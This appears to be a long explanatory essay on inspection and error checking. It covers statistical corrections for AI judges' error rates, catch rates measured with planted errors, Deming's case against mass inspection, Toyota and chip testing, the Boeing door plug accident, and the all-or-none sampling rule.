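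A second AI model used as a checker may make the same mistakes as the first, just as a second person may. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Separately written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers. The catalogue judge showed no sign of favouring its own maker's model, and its net error was about four points for that model and for the others. But it had catalogue entries to compare with each title. A judge relying on its own knowledge is more likely to have the same gaps as the model it checks.

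### Correcting an AI judge's count

If people check a subsample of what the AI judge has checked, they can estimate d and f and use them to correct the overall count. The judge flags a share q = pd + (1 − p)f of all items. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (d − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. Suppose a judge with the accuracy measured for GPT-5.4 flags 10% of a company's documents. The corrected error rate is (0.10 − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032), or about 8%.

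That figure is imprecise, because three false alarms in 94 items are compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The corrected error rate would be 10% at the low end of that range and just over 1% at the high end. The correction can also give impossible results. In the catalogue study, one catalogue had only three human-checked titles that could be used to estimate one of the judge's two error rates, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the method also becomes unstable when d − f is small, because the judge then flags good and bad items almost equally often.

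An alternative is to start from the error rate people found and use the AI judge only to adjust it. Suppose people check a random 200 items and find 8% wrong. The judge flagged 11% of those items but only 10% of the whole batch, so the sample probably had slightly more errors than the batch overall. The simplest adjustment subtracts that one-point difference from 8%, giving 7%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge has almost no influence.

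This method needs a fresh human-checked sample for every AI model it measures. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse the same estimates of d and f for a new model, but only if the judge is equally accurate on that model's work. People also have to check some items that the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged items would reveal its false alarms but not its misses. They should reach their own verdict before they see the judge's, because seeing it first can sway them.

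Neither method is much help with very rare errors. If one item in 1,000 is wrong and the judge wrongly flags 3% of good items, nearly all the flags are false. To estimate that 3% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 112,000 good items. The judge may still be useful for finding errors if somebody can look at everything it flags.

### Deciding when to ask a human

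Human checks are the expensive part, so it matters which items get them. Ham and colleagues designed a method called SCALE that decides between two possible error rates, such as 10% and 20%, as cheaply as it can while keeping the risks of a wrong decision below chosen limits. It extends Wald's sequential test, in which each result multiplies the evidence for one rate over the other:

1. If nobody knows how accurate the AI judge is, people and the judge both check a pilot sample until it contains enough wrong items and enough right ones to estimate d and f.
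2. The user collects a fixed pool of items, at least as many as a test with human checks alone would need.
3. The program takes the next item and either sends it straight to a person or gives it to the AI judge. It chooses at random, with probabilities worked out in advance from the costs and from which rate the evidence currently favours.
4. The result changes the running evidence. After an AI verdict, the program may also send the item to a person, and it gives priority to the verdicts that leave most to learn.
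5. Checking stops when the evidence reaches an upper or lower limit. If d and f came from a pilot, the limits are wider to allow for mistakes in those estimates.
6. If the pool runs out first, a final test on a set of items fixed in advance settles the matter. In the version with a pilot, people check every item in that set that they have not already seen.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct items. It would flag 32% of items if the true error rate were 20%, and 26% if it were 10%. A flag therefore multiplies the evidence for the higher rate by 32/26, or about 1.23. An error found by a person multiplies it by 2. If the judge has already flagged that error, the program avoids counting it twice by multiplying by only a further 1.625, which brings the total to 2.

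In simulations with this judge, SCALE saved the most when a human check cost ten times as much as an AI check. If an AI check costs one unit, SCALE cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for human checks alone and 2,021 for AI checks alone. SCALE saved nothing over human checks alone when a human check cost only twice as much as an AI check, and nothing over AI checks alone when it cost fifty times as much. These simulations took the judge's accuracy as known, so the savings do not include the cost of a pilot to measure it.

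The mathematics also assumes that a human check is always correct, so the stated risks would not hold with inspectors like those See studied, who rejected 35% of good parts. A user could have several experts judge each human-checked item, but each check would then cost more.

### Planting errors to measure a catch rate

Real errors are often too rare to give a useful estimate of d. If 1% of items are wrong, a random subsample of 500 contains only about five errors. Someone can instead plant errors in items known to be right and mix them with the ordinary work without telling the checker which they are. If the checker finds 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% range of about 60% to 86%. If the same checker also finds 45 real errors, there were probably about 60 in all, of which about 15 remain.

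Researchers test airport security officers in much this way. See and colleagues describe seven studies of more than 1,000 officers at ten American airports. In the later studies, officers worked at computers at real checkpoints, with the usual noise and bustle, and looked at X-ray images of mock bags that resembled ordinary luggage. Some of the bags contained threats, and officers differed widely in how many they found. No ability test or background measure they tried explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so employers have to test people on the screening task itself to learn how well they do it.

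A cheaper method is to have a second inspector recheck the work. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* gives a formula from Juran for the first inspector's catch rate. An inspector who rejects 45 items, five of them good, has caught 40 defects. If the recheck finds ten more, the catch rate is 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 80%. But the formula assumes that the recheck finds every missed defect. If it found only 80% of them, the first inspector's catch rate was about 76%. Planted errors avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows where they all are.

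The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Misspelt names are easy to plant and to spot, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the same checker would notice a plausible payment to the wrong company. Serious errors need their own tests, based on past failures where possible. If a tenth of the test items contain errors, the checker may look harder than usual, and the measured catch rate will then be too high for ordinary work, where errors are rare. Planting errors continuously at a steady low rate, with prompt feedback, avoids this problem and may also keep people alert, but somebody must keep an exact list and remove every planted error before the work goes to a customer.

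## Why did Deming oppose dependence on mass inspection, and was he right?

Deming opposed dependence on mass inspection because inspectors find errors only after they occur, overlook some of them and leave their causes in place. He was right that a factory can't improve its process just by checking more of its output. But checking improves what customers receive, and Deming accepted that it is necessary for some work in which errors are inevitable and intolerable.

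### Too late to change the product

Deming set out 14 points for managers in *Out of the Crisis*. The third, as the Deming Institute prints it, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." In it, he tells managers to make mass inspection unnecessary by getting the product right from the start.

Managers therefore have to make inspectors unnecessary before removing them. Deming's 1975 paper mentions a company that lowered its defect count by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors. He remarked that this works until the defective goods start coming back with claims.

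Deming's first objection was that inspection happens after the defect has been made. An inspector can reject a part with a badly drilled hole but can't undo the drilling. Factories that relied on inspection made their products, sorted out the bad ones, and then repaired or scrapped them. Deming compared this to burning toast and then scraping it, according to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*.

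Hunter points out in *Inspection is too late* that Deming credited Harold Dodge with the saying "You can not inspect quality into a product", which people often attribute to Deming himself. Dodge saw no conflict between the saying and his own sampling tables. In a 1942 statement quoted by NIST, he described acceptance inspection as a way both to protect consumers and to encourage producers to control their processes. The saying is about where quality comes from, so a buyer can agree with it and still want to know whether a particular delivery is good.

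### Twenty workers and a box of beads

Inspection also leaves the cause of the errors in place. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, a speech to a conference in New Delhi, Deming (1971) showed this with a chart of 20 workers who did essentially the same job and had each made about the same number of items that week. On average, 2% of the items were defective, and the rate varied between workers only as much as chance would explain. Deming concluded that the workers formed one stable process with a capability of 2% defective, and that they had already given the job all they had to offer. Managers could find and reduce the faults in the system or accept the 2%.

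If 20 equally good workers each made 500 items with a 2% defect rate, they would average ten defective items each, but chance alone would typically give the unluckiest about 16 and the luckiest about five. A manager who didn't know this might reprimand the unluckiest and praise the luckiest. The next week, both would probably have about ten. The reprimand would seem to have worked and the praise would seem to have made a good worker careless, while the factory's defect rate stayed at 2%.

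In the 1975 paper, Deming described a personnel manager who wanted to give a monthly prize and half a day off to whichever of 50 workers had the smallest share of defects. All 50 were in statistical control, so the prize would have been a lottery. Deming saw no harm in a lottery if the company called it one. He worried that conscientious workers who lost would look for faults in their own methods, change things that were working, and make their results more variable.

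More thorough inspection doesn't change the 2% defect rate either. The 20 workers in the example make 10,000 items a week, of which 200 are defective. If inspectors check every item and catch 80% of the defects, they remove 160 and let 40 through. Better inspectors would let fewer through, but the workers would still make another 200 defective items the following week, and the company would still pay for another 10,000 checks.

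Still, the inspectors reduce the share of defective items that customers receive from 2% to about 0.4%. Deming wrote in *Out of the Crisis* that inspection "does not improve the quality", which is true of the items the factory makes but not of those it delivers. To do as well without inspectors, the factory would have to cut its own defect rate by four-fifths. It would then save the cost of the checks and of most of the scrapped items every week.

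Deming taught the same lesson with red and white beads. In his demonstration, volunteers played workers whose job was to produce white beads, and each dipped a paddle into a box that also contained red ones. Deming played the foreman, praising some workers and scolding others, while inspectors counted the red beads. If the paddle holds 50 beads and a fifth of the beads in the box are red, an average load contains 10 red beads, but the best of six workers will typically have about 6 and the worst about 14. Neither scolding the workers nor counting more carefully can help, because the workers control nothing that affects the result, which will improve only if someone takes red beads out of the box.

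The beads explain Deming's idea well, but they aren't evidence for it, because he designed the game so that the workers couldn't affect the results. In a real factory, someone has to use a control chart to show that the process is stable. Baudin wrote in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that the beads are a reasonable model of deliveries from an outside supplier, where the order of production is usually lost. Inside a factory, though, the order in which good and bad items appear can help people find the cause of defects, for example when every defect comes in the first ten minutes after a tool change.

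### Inspection as a process with its own faults

Deming's third objection was that inspection is unreliable, and the measured catch rates of around 80% support this. He was as concerned about false alarms as about misses. In the 1971 speech, he warned that inspectors who reject good work can demoralise the people who produced it. In his 1975 paper, he described measurement as a process, "the product of which is figures", and said that a method of measurement should show statistical control before anyone trusts it.

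This also means managers can improve inspection in the same way as production. At one company, a calculation showed that each inspector should check only 60 items a day to reach the required reliability at the lowest cost. The company would have struggled to find enough inspectors, or enough room for them. A statistician instead suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial period the best workload had tripled. Deming told this story to show that a calculation gives the best answer only for existing conditions, which managers can change.

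Defects that get past an inspector can do more damage later in production. If a product contains 20 parts, each from a process with a 2% defect rate, about a third of the finished products will have at least one bad part (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Deming called this multiplying effect "astounding". A worker who receives bad parts can't make a good product however carefully she works, and he thought she would soon stop trying. So he wanted managers to assure quality at every step. In some circumstances, he would consider paying workers to throw out bad parts that reached them, though he advised caution.

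### How much of the trouble belongs to the system?

The last premise is that most errors come from the system, which only managers can change. In 1975 Deming attributed 85% of trouble to the system and the other 15% to special causes. By the time of *Out of the Crisis* he had raised the system's share to 94%, according to a passage quoted by the Deming Institute. He measured neither figure and presented both as impressions from his experience. He also said in 1975 that the shares would change as a company removed one cause after another.

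The premise is also partly a matter of definition. Deming's 1971 speech describes a skilled woman who placed a stencil to print figures on dials made by 100 other workers. A misprint was expensive because the instrument had already been calibrated. Her manager said she knew her job and every dial she spoiled could have been a good one, and Deming agreed. But her weekly number of misprints was in statistical control, so he concluded that she could not reduce it without a completely fresh start. The manager could either accept her error rate as the capability of the process or develop a new way to print the figures.

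Deming attributed her misprints to the process, not to her as many people would, because criticising her would not have made them rarer. On this reading, the 94% is less important than his prediction that pressure on individuals won't lower the error rate of a stable process. He supported this prediction with cases, such as the truck company whose warning letters had not reduced its drivers' mistakes, rather than with a controlled comparison.

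But the prediction applies to honest mistakes. When people do bad work because they expect not to be caught, checking can remove that cause, as Olken's village audits showed.

"Only managers" is also too strong if it means that workers have nothing to contribute. Deming praised Japan's quality circles, groups of four to eight workers who studied and revised their own part of the production system. He reported that they had three million members by 1975, and saw them as management handing over part of its responsibility. Improvement depends on somebody having the authority to change the thread, the lighting or the instructions, whatever their job title.

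### Deming's changing view of acceptance sampling

Deming did not always condemn acceptance sampling. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan 1969* (1969), he listed it among the uses of statistics, "where appropriate", to guarantee a limit on the average outgoing error rate. He went further in the 1971 speech, saying that suppliers couldn't predict the cost of making a product unless they knew how the buyer would judge it, including the batch size, the sample size and the number of errors allowed. He thought economical production required a plan for accepting batches as much as it required a specification for a single item.

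Deming thought buyers could also use the same samples to plot the share of defective items in each delivery on a control chart. The chart shows whether the supplier has special causes to clear up or needs to make a fundamental change, in which case the buyer can send experts to help. Deming said that some of the best gains from statistical methods had come from helping suppliers.

By 1975 Deming was less enthusiastic about acceptance sampling. He still called it an important method, but said that it only determines what to do with goods already on hand and "does not build quality that is not already there". According to Baudin, Deming denounced it in *Out of the Crisis* as a waste of money that guarantees some customers will get defective products. He now argued that, for a stable process, inspecting either everything or nothing costs least.

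The arithmetic supports both the earlier praise and the later attack. With full sorting of rejected batches, the earlier plan of 100 checks and two allowed errors limits the average outgoing error rate to about 1.3%. That would satisfy a buyer who used to receive 5% defective, but not one whose competitors have almost no defects. Sampling looks worse as the standard rises, which is one reason an engineer in 1950 and one in 1986 could reasonably disagree about it.

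Some electronics buyers tended to see an error allowance as a target. In *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* (Electronic Design, 1994), Bob Pease, an engineer at the chip maker National Semiconductor, retold a story about a 1960s transistor company that had agreed to an acceptable quality level of 2%. Its tester therefore packed 98 good transistors and two bad ones in each box, until a customer noticed that the bad ones were always in the same corner.

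### The exceptions

Deming made exceptions to his third point for work in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable". *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012), on Michel Baudin's blog, discusses Deming's two examples: complicated integrated circuits, and a bank's calculations and other paperwork. Nobody knew how to make such circuits without some being faulty, and nobody wanted to use the faulty ones, so the good had to be separated from the bad.

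Both conditions have to hold. A company may do better to put up with inevitable mistakes if they do little harm, and it should change the process to prevent intolerable mistakes if they are avoidable.

Errors that were once inevitable can also become avoidable. Baudin found the bank example odd by 2012, because customers who pay a bill online expect the computer to debit the exact amount without anyone checking it. Better processes had removed that exception. But accurate arithmetic doesn't establish whether an unusual payment should go ahead, and Baudin thought that a customer who occasionally moves $300,000 from Russia to the United States should still expect a person to validate the transfer.

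Deming later widened the exceptions. According to Curious Cat, his last book, *The New Economics*, calls dependence on inspection hazardous and costly but allows for 100% inspection where safety is at stake. This filled a gap in his earlier position. In 1975 he had written that even a scrupulous manufacturer with good statistical controls will occasionally let a defective item out, and can do no more than exercise due care. That standard is sensible when an unbalanced wheel would make a car vibrate, but poor when a defect could make the wheel fall off.

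However, checking every item isn't always possible. Makers of injectable drugs, for example, have to rely mainly on a validated sterilisation process, which is about as close as an industry can get to following Deming's third point.

### Toyota and checks at the source

Toyota didn't get its results by checking less, though it is often cited as proof that Deming was right. Lean Blog's *Re-Discovering W. Edwards Deming* (2006) contrasts Deming's statistical sampling with Toyota's preference for checking every item or making the check unnecessary. This overstates the difference for the later Deming, who had turned against acceptance sampling but still relied on samples for control charts.

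Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who taught at Toyota, wanted people to catch a mistake before it became a defect. He called this *source inspection*. His best-known example is a small switch that needed two springs. Workers sometimes forgot one, and the company sent inspectors to customers to deal with the complaints. Shingo had the workers begin each switch by putting two springs in a dish. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the worker knew the switch was incomplete and could fix it on the spot.

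This is an example of *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, which means arranging work so that a mistake is either impossible or obvious. Another example is a part that fits only one way round. Toyota combined such devices with *jidoka*, in which a machine stops itself, or a worker stops the line, as soon as something goes wrong. Production doesn't resume until someone finds the cause, so everyone has a reason to look for it.

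The main advantage of a device that checks every item is that it detects problems faster than sampling. Suppose a machine makes 100 items an hour and starts to get 10% of them wrong. A worker who checks five items at the end of each hour has a 41% chance of finding a bad one each time, so the first will take about 2.4 hours to find on average. By then the machine will have made about 24 bad items. The device would stop the machine at the first one.

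A mistake-proofing device only works on mistakes somebody has foreseen, though. The dish reveals a missing spring but not a weak one. A factory can also use control charts, which can detect a problem nobody has foreseen, as long as it affects what the charts measure.

Toyota's example supports Deming's view that people should find causes early and change the process. It counts against reading his third point as advice to check less, because a poka-yoke device is a form of 100% inspection, done cheaply and at the right moment. The example can't show how much each practice contributed, since Toyota also changed its training, stock levels and dealings with suppliers. Car makers also kept ordinary inspection. Michel Baudin noted on his blog in 2012 that even the best of them still tested every engine before assembly and had people look over the paint. He later added that in the 1980s the car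 industry had changed the main purpose of its inspections from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

### Chip makers, who test everything

Pease thought the semiconductor industry was a direct counterexample to Deming's view. National Semiconductor tested its amplifier chips once on the silicon wafer, where 80% to 93% typically passed, and again after packaging, where another 1% to 3% failed. Customers paid about 38 cents for a package of four amplifiers, and about four packages in a million were bad, down from about 800 in a million ten years earlier. Pease credited the improvement to better tests.

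These results depend on machines. If 10% of chips are faulty before testing, the tests have to catch 99.996% of the faulty ones for only about four in a million to reach customers. Human inspectors who caught 80% would let through 20,000 bad chips for every million made. Baudin argues that Deming failed to distinguish human inspection from automatic testing, at least in *Out of the Crisis*, and that his criticisms of human inspection don't all apply to automatic testing. A properly calibrated machine gives consistent results even when defects are so rare that a human inspector might lose interest. But people still have to write the tests, so the machine will consistently pass a fault they didn't think to test for.

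Electronic Design describes how the company dealt with such gaps. When customers found a batch of bad parts, engineers often added a test for that fault. Years later, a manager might propose dropping the test because it rarely found anything. Melodie McClenon, who ran one of the test engineering groups, would fight to keep it by showing that it still stopped one bad part in a million. Pease agreed with her because a test lasting a few milliseconds could also prevent a disaster on one day in a thousand. An ordinary sample would almost never include a one-in-a-million defect.

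He also explained why the company didn't improve the process until it no longer needed tests. Engineers can raise the share of good chips by spacing the circuits more widely or adding spare ones, but then fewer chips fit on a wafer. If a wafer holds 1,000 chips and 90% work, it yields 900 good ones. If wider spacing reduces the number to 850 and 99% of those work, it yields about 842. The company made more good chips at a lower cost by letting the process produce some bad ones and throwing them away. Large processors could be commercially viable even when only 10% to 40% of them worked.

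Deming would have objected to this less than Pease expected. Pease said he had never heard anyone say that Deming's advice didn't apply to semiconductors, but Deming himself had made that exception in *Out of the Crisis*. Deming had also said in 1971 that the best course is sometimes to accept a process as it is. Pease had hoped to debate the matter with him and sent him an early letter about it, but Deming died in December 1993, before the column appeared.

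The industry's record is strong evidence that automatic testing of every item can deliver excellent quality even when the process produces many failures. It is weaker evidence for Pease's claim that testing *drives* quality, because the company also improved its designs and machinery over those ten years. Pease acknowledged that good design and manufacturing mattered. He added that engineers used test results to find the causes of failures and fix the process. Deming had recommended using inspection results in this way.

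### Boeing and the missing bolts

Boeing's 2019 changes to quality control sounded much like Deming's third point. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* describes a new tool that halved the work in one job where the 787's wing joins its body. Boeing said the tool was so accurate that nobody needed to inspect the result. It was also redesigning parts and reordering work to make assembly easier. At the same time, it planned to drop thousands of quality checks and cut about 450 inspector posts that year and possibly as many the next, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Boeing Co. overhauls quality controls* (2019).

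In *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*, Gates reported that inspectors objected, pointing to a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets. Boeing replied that its monitoring had worked as intended by identifying problems. That reply would satisfy Deming only if Boeing fixed the problems before it removed the checks.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) reconstructs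 what happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023:

1. Five rivets next to the plug needed replacing. On 6 September, a mechanic and a quality inspector working for the fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded that the job was done. Boeing's own quality staff looked the same day and found that someone had only painted over the rivets.
2. On 18 September, someone opened the plug so that Spirit could do the repair, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection when the plug went back. Nobody created one.
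3. On the evening of 19 September, someone closed the plug without the bolts. No member of the specialist door team was on duty.
4. On 20 September, a quality inspector gave final approval to a related job. She checked that all the steps of the rivet repair had been signed off, but this did not involve looking at the aircraft. Interior panels already covered the plug.

Within two weeks, inspection caught one defect and missed a worse one on the same few feet of fuselage. Boeing's staff caught the painted rivets, which an inspector for the supplier had signed off. The repair they demanded then led to someone leaving out the bolts. Deming often complained about the cost of rework, and this case shows that rework can also introduce an error worse than the one it corrects.

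The causes of the missing record closely fit Deming's account of a faulty system. Boeing's instruction for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which workers needed a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and people had struggled to comply with it for at least ten years. Opening a door plug was unusual work, and the team's most experienced member was on leave on both days. Others had learned mainly by following a colleague around. Boeing had also hired many people with no manufacturing experience after the pandemic. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25–30% in a decade.

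Managers knew about some of this. In June 2023, Boeing began a risk review of part removals because of repeated problems with the instruction, and the review was still going on when the accident happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, also audited the company's quality system that June. The FAA had accepted Boeing's earlier corrections to the removal process, which didn't work, and the NTSB found that the FAA's audit planning and records made repeated faults hard to spot.

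Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug. In NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the same weaknesses could just as easily have led to other manufacturing errors and perhaps other accidents. OPB (2025) reported her saying that an accident like this happens only after "multiple system failures". Finding and punishing one worker would not have corrected those failures.

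The missing inspection still mattered. A photograph that Boeing staff sent to one another on the evening of 19 September shows the closed plug with no bolts or other hardware in the three visible locations. An inspector assigned to check the plug would probably have seen the fault. But a check that starts only when somebody fills in a form depends on the process it is supposed to check. A larger sample of removal records would therefore not have helped, just as an auditor can't find an unrecorded bill by checking the recorded ones.

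The accident is weak evidence about the job cuts of 2019. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and didn't mention the cuts in that finding. Boeing's rules still required the inspection that didn't take place. After the accident, Boeing said it had increased the number of quality inspectors since 2019. To learn whether dropping thousands of checks did harm, someone would need to compare the errors that escaped from those jobs before and after the change.

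Boeing responded by strengthening both inspection and the production process. It added inspections during assembly and, according to Boeing, began to inspect and approve 737 fuselages before they left the supplier. It also added about 300 hours of training material and put coaches on the production lines. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* says that the company halved the length of the removal instruction and issued more than 10,000 simplified installation plans. It reports an average of 40% fewer defects in 737 fuselage assembly than in 2025, which it credits partly to more inspection. Because Boeing was making many changes at once, the figure can't show whether the extra inspections or the clearer instructions reduced defects more.

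## When does a sample say nothing about the rest of the batch?

A random sample gives a buyer no information about the unchecked items if every item has the same known chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The American statistician Alexander Mood proved this in 1943, and Deming used the theorem in his case against acceptance sampling. But if the error rate differs from batch to batch, or the buyer doesn't know it, the buyer can learn a great deal about the unchecked items from a sample.

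### Mood's theorem

Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of getting each item wrong, regardless of how the other items turn out. A buyer who knows this checks 100 random items from a batch of 1,000. Whether the buyer finds five errors or none, they should expect 2% of the other 900 items, or 18, to be wrong. Similarly, a run of sixes doesn't change the chance of rolling a six on the next throw of a die.

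The proof combines the two formulas behind acceptance probabilities. Let X be the number of errors in a batch of N items, r the number in a random sample of n, and s the number in the remainder, so that X = r + s. The process makes each item independently, so X follows the binomial formula. Once X is fixed, r follows the hypergeometric formula. Multiplying the two and cancelling factorials gives the probability of finding r errors in the sample and leaving s in the remainder:

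[C(n, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ] × [C(N − n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ]

The first bracket is the probability of r errors in the sample, and the second is the probability of s errors in the remainder. Neither bracket contains the other's variable, so the two counts are independent.

With a process like this one, the rest of a failed batch is no worse on average than the rest of a batch that passed, which undermines the usual plan of checking the rest only if the sample contains too many errors.

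Even when the theorem applies, a sample gives information about the whole batch, because the sample is part of it. In the example, the expected number of errors in the whole batch is 18 + r, where r is the number of errors in the sample. That is 23 if the sample contains five errors and 18 if it contains none. Allison and Ude took the theorem to mean that a sample gives no information about the whole batch, and argued this in the magazine *Quality Australia* in January 1991. Barnett (1991) explained their mistake in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*.

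The buyer learns little this way. Barnett calculated that the sample reduces the variance of the estimated total by n/N, the share of the batch checked, so checking 100 items out of 1,000 removes 10% of the variance. Even this gain disappears if the buyer replaces the errors found with items known to be good, because the only errors left are then those in the 900 unchecked items, which average 18 whatever the sample showed.

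### When batches vary more or less than chance

The theorem depends on how much the number of errors varies from batch to batch. The *covariance* of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For errors in the sample and errors in the remainder, it is

n(N − n) ÷ (N(N − 1)) × [Var(X) − Np(1 − p)]

Here p is the average error rate across all batches and Var(X) is the variance of the number of errors per batch. A steady process would produce a variance of Np(1 − p) by chance alone. If Var(X) equals Np(1 − p), the covariance is zero, as it must be under Mood's conditions.

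If batches vary more than chance would explain, the covariance is positive, so a bad sample suggests a bad remainder. Deming gives an extreme case in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. A ladleful of methanol from a well-stirred tank car is almost identical to one from anywhere else in the tank, so one ladleful is enough to judge the whole tank. Deming said his advice about checking everything or nothing did not apply to such materials.

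If batches vary less than they would by chance, the covariance between defects in the sample and defects in the remainder is negative. The transistor maker in Pease's story packed exactly two bad transistors in every box of 100. Suppose a customer who knows this tests 50 of them at random. If both bad ones turn up, the other 50 are all good, so it would be wrong to reject them because the sample looked bad. If neither turns up, both are still in the box.

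### A steady supplier and a mixed one

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* works through a plan for a process with a steady 4% error rate. The inspector checks five items from each batch of 50 and rejects the batch if any is wrong. This rejects 18.5% of batches, but the accepted batches still have an average error rate of 3.6%.

Even that small improvement comes entirely from the five checked items, which are all good in an accepted batch. The other 45 still have an average error rate of 4%, which is 1.8 errors, or 3.6% of the full 50. The rejected batches average about 3.7% once the inspector removes the errors found in their samples, so the buyer has sent back nearly a fifth of the goods for almost no benefit.

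Now suppose that 90% of batches come from a process with a 1% error rate and 10% from one with a 10% error rate, for an average of 1.9%. An inspector checks 50 items from each batch and accepts the batch if there is no more than one error. The inspector will accept 91% of the good batches but only 3% of the bad ones. The average error rate among unchecked items is then about 1.04% in accepted batches and 5.9% in rejected ones. The inspector rejects about 18% of batches, roughly the same share as in the textbook example, but this time most of the rejected batches are bad.

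A buyer can't tell from the average error rate alone whether to expect this benefit. If every batch came from one steady process with a 1.9% error rate, the same plan would reject about 25% of the batches, and 1.9% of the unchecked items in the accepted ones would still be wrong. The next table compares what a buyer should expect in the rest of a batch after checking 50 items.

| Errors among 50 checked items | Expected error rate in the rest, steady 1.9% process | Expected error rate in the rest, mixed supply |
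|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 9.4% |

With the mixed supply, finding three errors in the check raises the chance that the batch is one of the bad ones from 10% to about 56%, whereas the steady process produces no bad batches.

A buyer can look for this difference in past inspection records. In batches of 1,000, a steady 1.9% process would average 19 errors, with a standard deviation of about 4. The mixed supply has the same average but a standard deviation of about 27. On a control chart of errors per batch, the bad batches would fall far outside the control limits.

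### The all-or-none rule

If a sample doesn't help predict the quality of the rest of the batch, the buyer only has to decide what share of the items to check. Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, and k2 the extra cost of letting a defective item through, such as taking apart a finished product to repair it. The buyer replaces a defective item in either case, so the replacement cost cancels out.

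A checked item costs k1. An unchecked one costs p × k2 on average. If the buyer checks a share f of the items, the average cost per item is

f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2

This cost changes linearly with f, so it is lowest when f is 0 or 1. The buyer should check nothing if p is less than k1/k2 and everything if p is greater. This is Deming's *all-or-none rule*. When p equals k1/k2, the *break-even* error rate, every choice of f costs the same.

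SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind the rule. The rule deals with one part at a time, and the buyer tests every finished product before it leaves. The finished product fails that test if the part is bad and passes if the part is good. The buyer also has spare parts to replace bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the checks on incoming parts catch every error.

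Deming applied the rule to a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. The engineer in charge told him that the tests found one or two bad circuits in every 10,000, so Deming took p as 0.00015. Each test cost 30 cents. Replacing a bad circuit after it was installed in a set cost 100 times as much, or $30, so the break-even error rate was 1%, far above the actual rate.

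Without the tests, bad circuits would have cost the company less than half a cent per circuit on average, so the tests wasted about 29.6 cents on each one. A set contained at least 60 circuits, so the waste came to $17.76 per set, nearly 10% of the manufacturing cost. The engineer had told Deming that the company didn't need statistical quality control at first because it inspected everything.

By contrast, Deming recommended checking every transaction in his example of a bank or department store. Work passes from one section to another, and checking a transaction in one section costs 25 cents. Correcting an error later costs an average of $500, so the break-even error rate is one in 2,000. The section can achieve at best about one error in 1,000 transactions, so unchecked errors would cost at least 50 cents per transaction, twice the cost of checking.

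But he also said that the checker might find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If a check catches a share d of errors, it saves p × d × k2, so the break-even error rate rises to k1 ÷ (d × k2). With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 25-cent check saves 25 cents if it catches half the errors and about 33 cents if it catches two-thirds. The case for checking everything is therefore much weaker than it is under the simple rule.

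Deming proposed improving the system, for example with better lighting and more legible figures, and changing the check. For critical work, two people would make the same calculation separately from clean copies, and a machine would compare the results. If each made one error in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. A smudged figure could mislead both, though, so Deming wanted them to stop and trace any figure that someone might misread.

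The rule also applies to rare serious errors if the buyer includes their harm in k2. In the earlier office example, serious errors cost an average of $100 per item, so the office should check every item if a check costs less than $100 and reliably catches the error. The office can estimate how often these errors occur from past losses.

Deming used the rule to attack the standard sampling plans. He complained that MIL-STD-105D did not account for costs and could lead to a plan costing twice as much as 100% inspection. He regretted that such plans were prominent in textbooks, including his own on sampling.

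### When the error rate is unknown or changes

The rule is correct when its assumptions hold, but statisticians objected to the wider conclusion that sampling plans are a waste of money. Barlow and Zhang published a critique in 1984 and later a Bayesian analysis, which treats the error rate as uncertain and updates the estimate as results come in. Vardeman (1986) argued that inspection has a legitimate role in modern quality control, and Vander Wiel and Vardeman (1994) examined when all-or-none policies are best.

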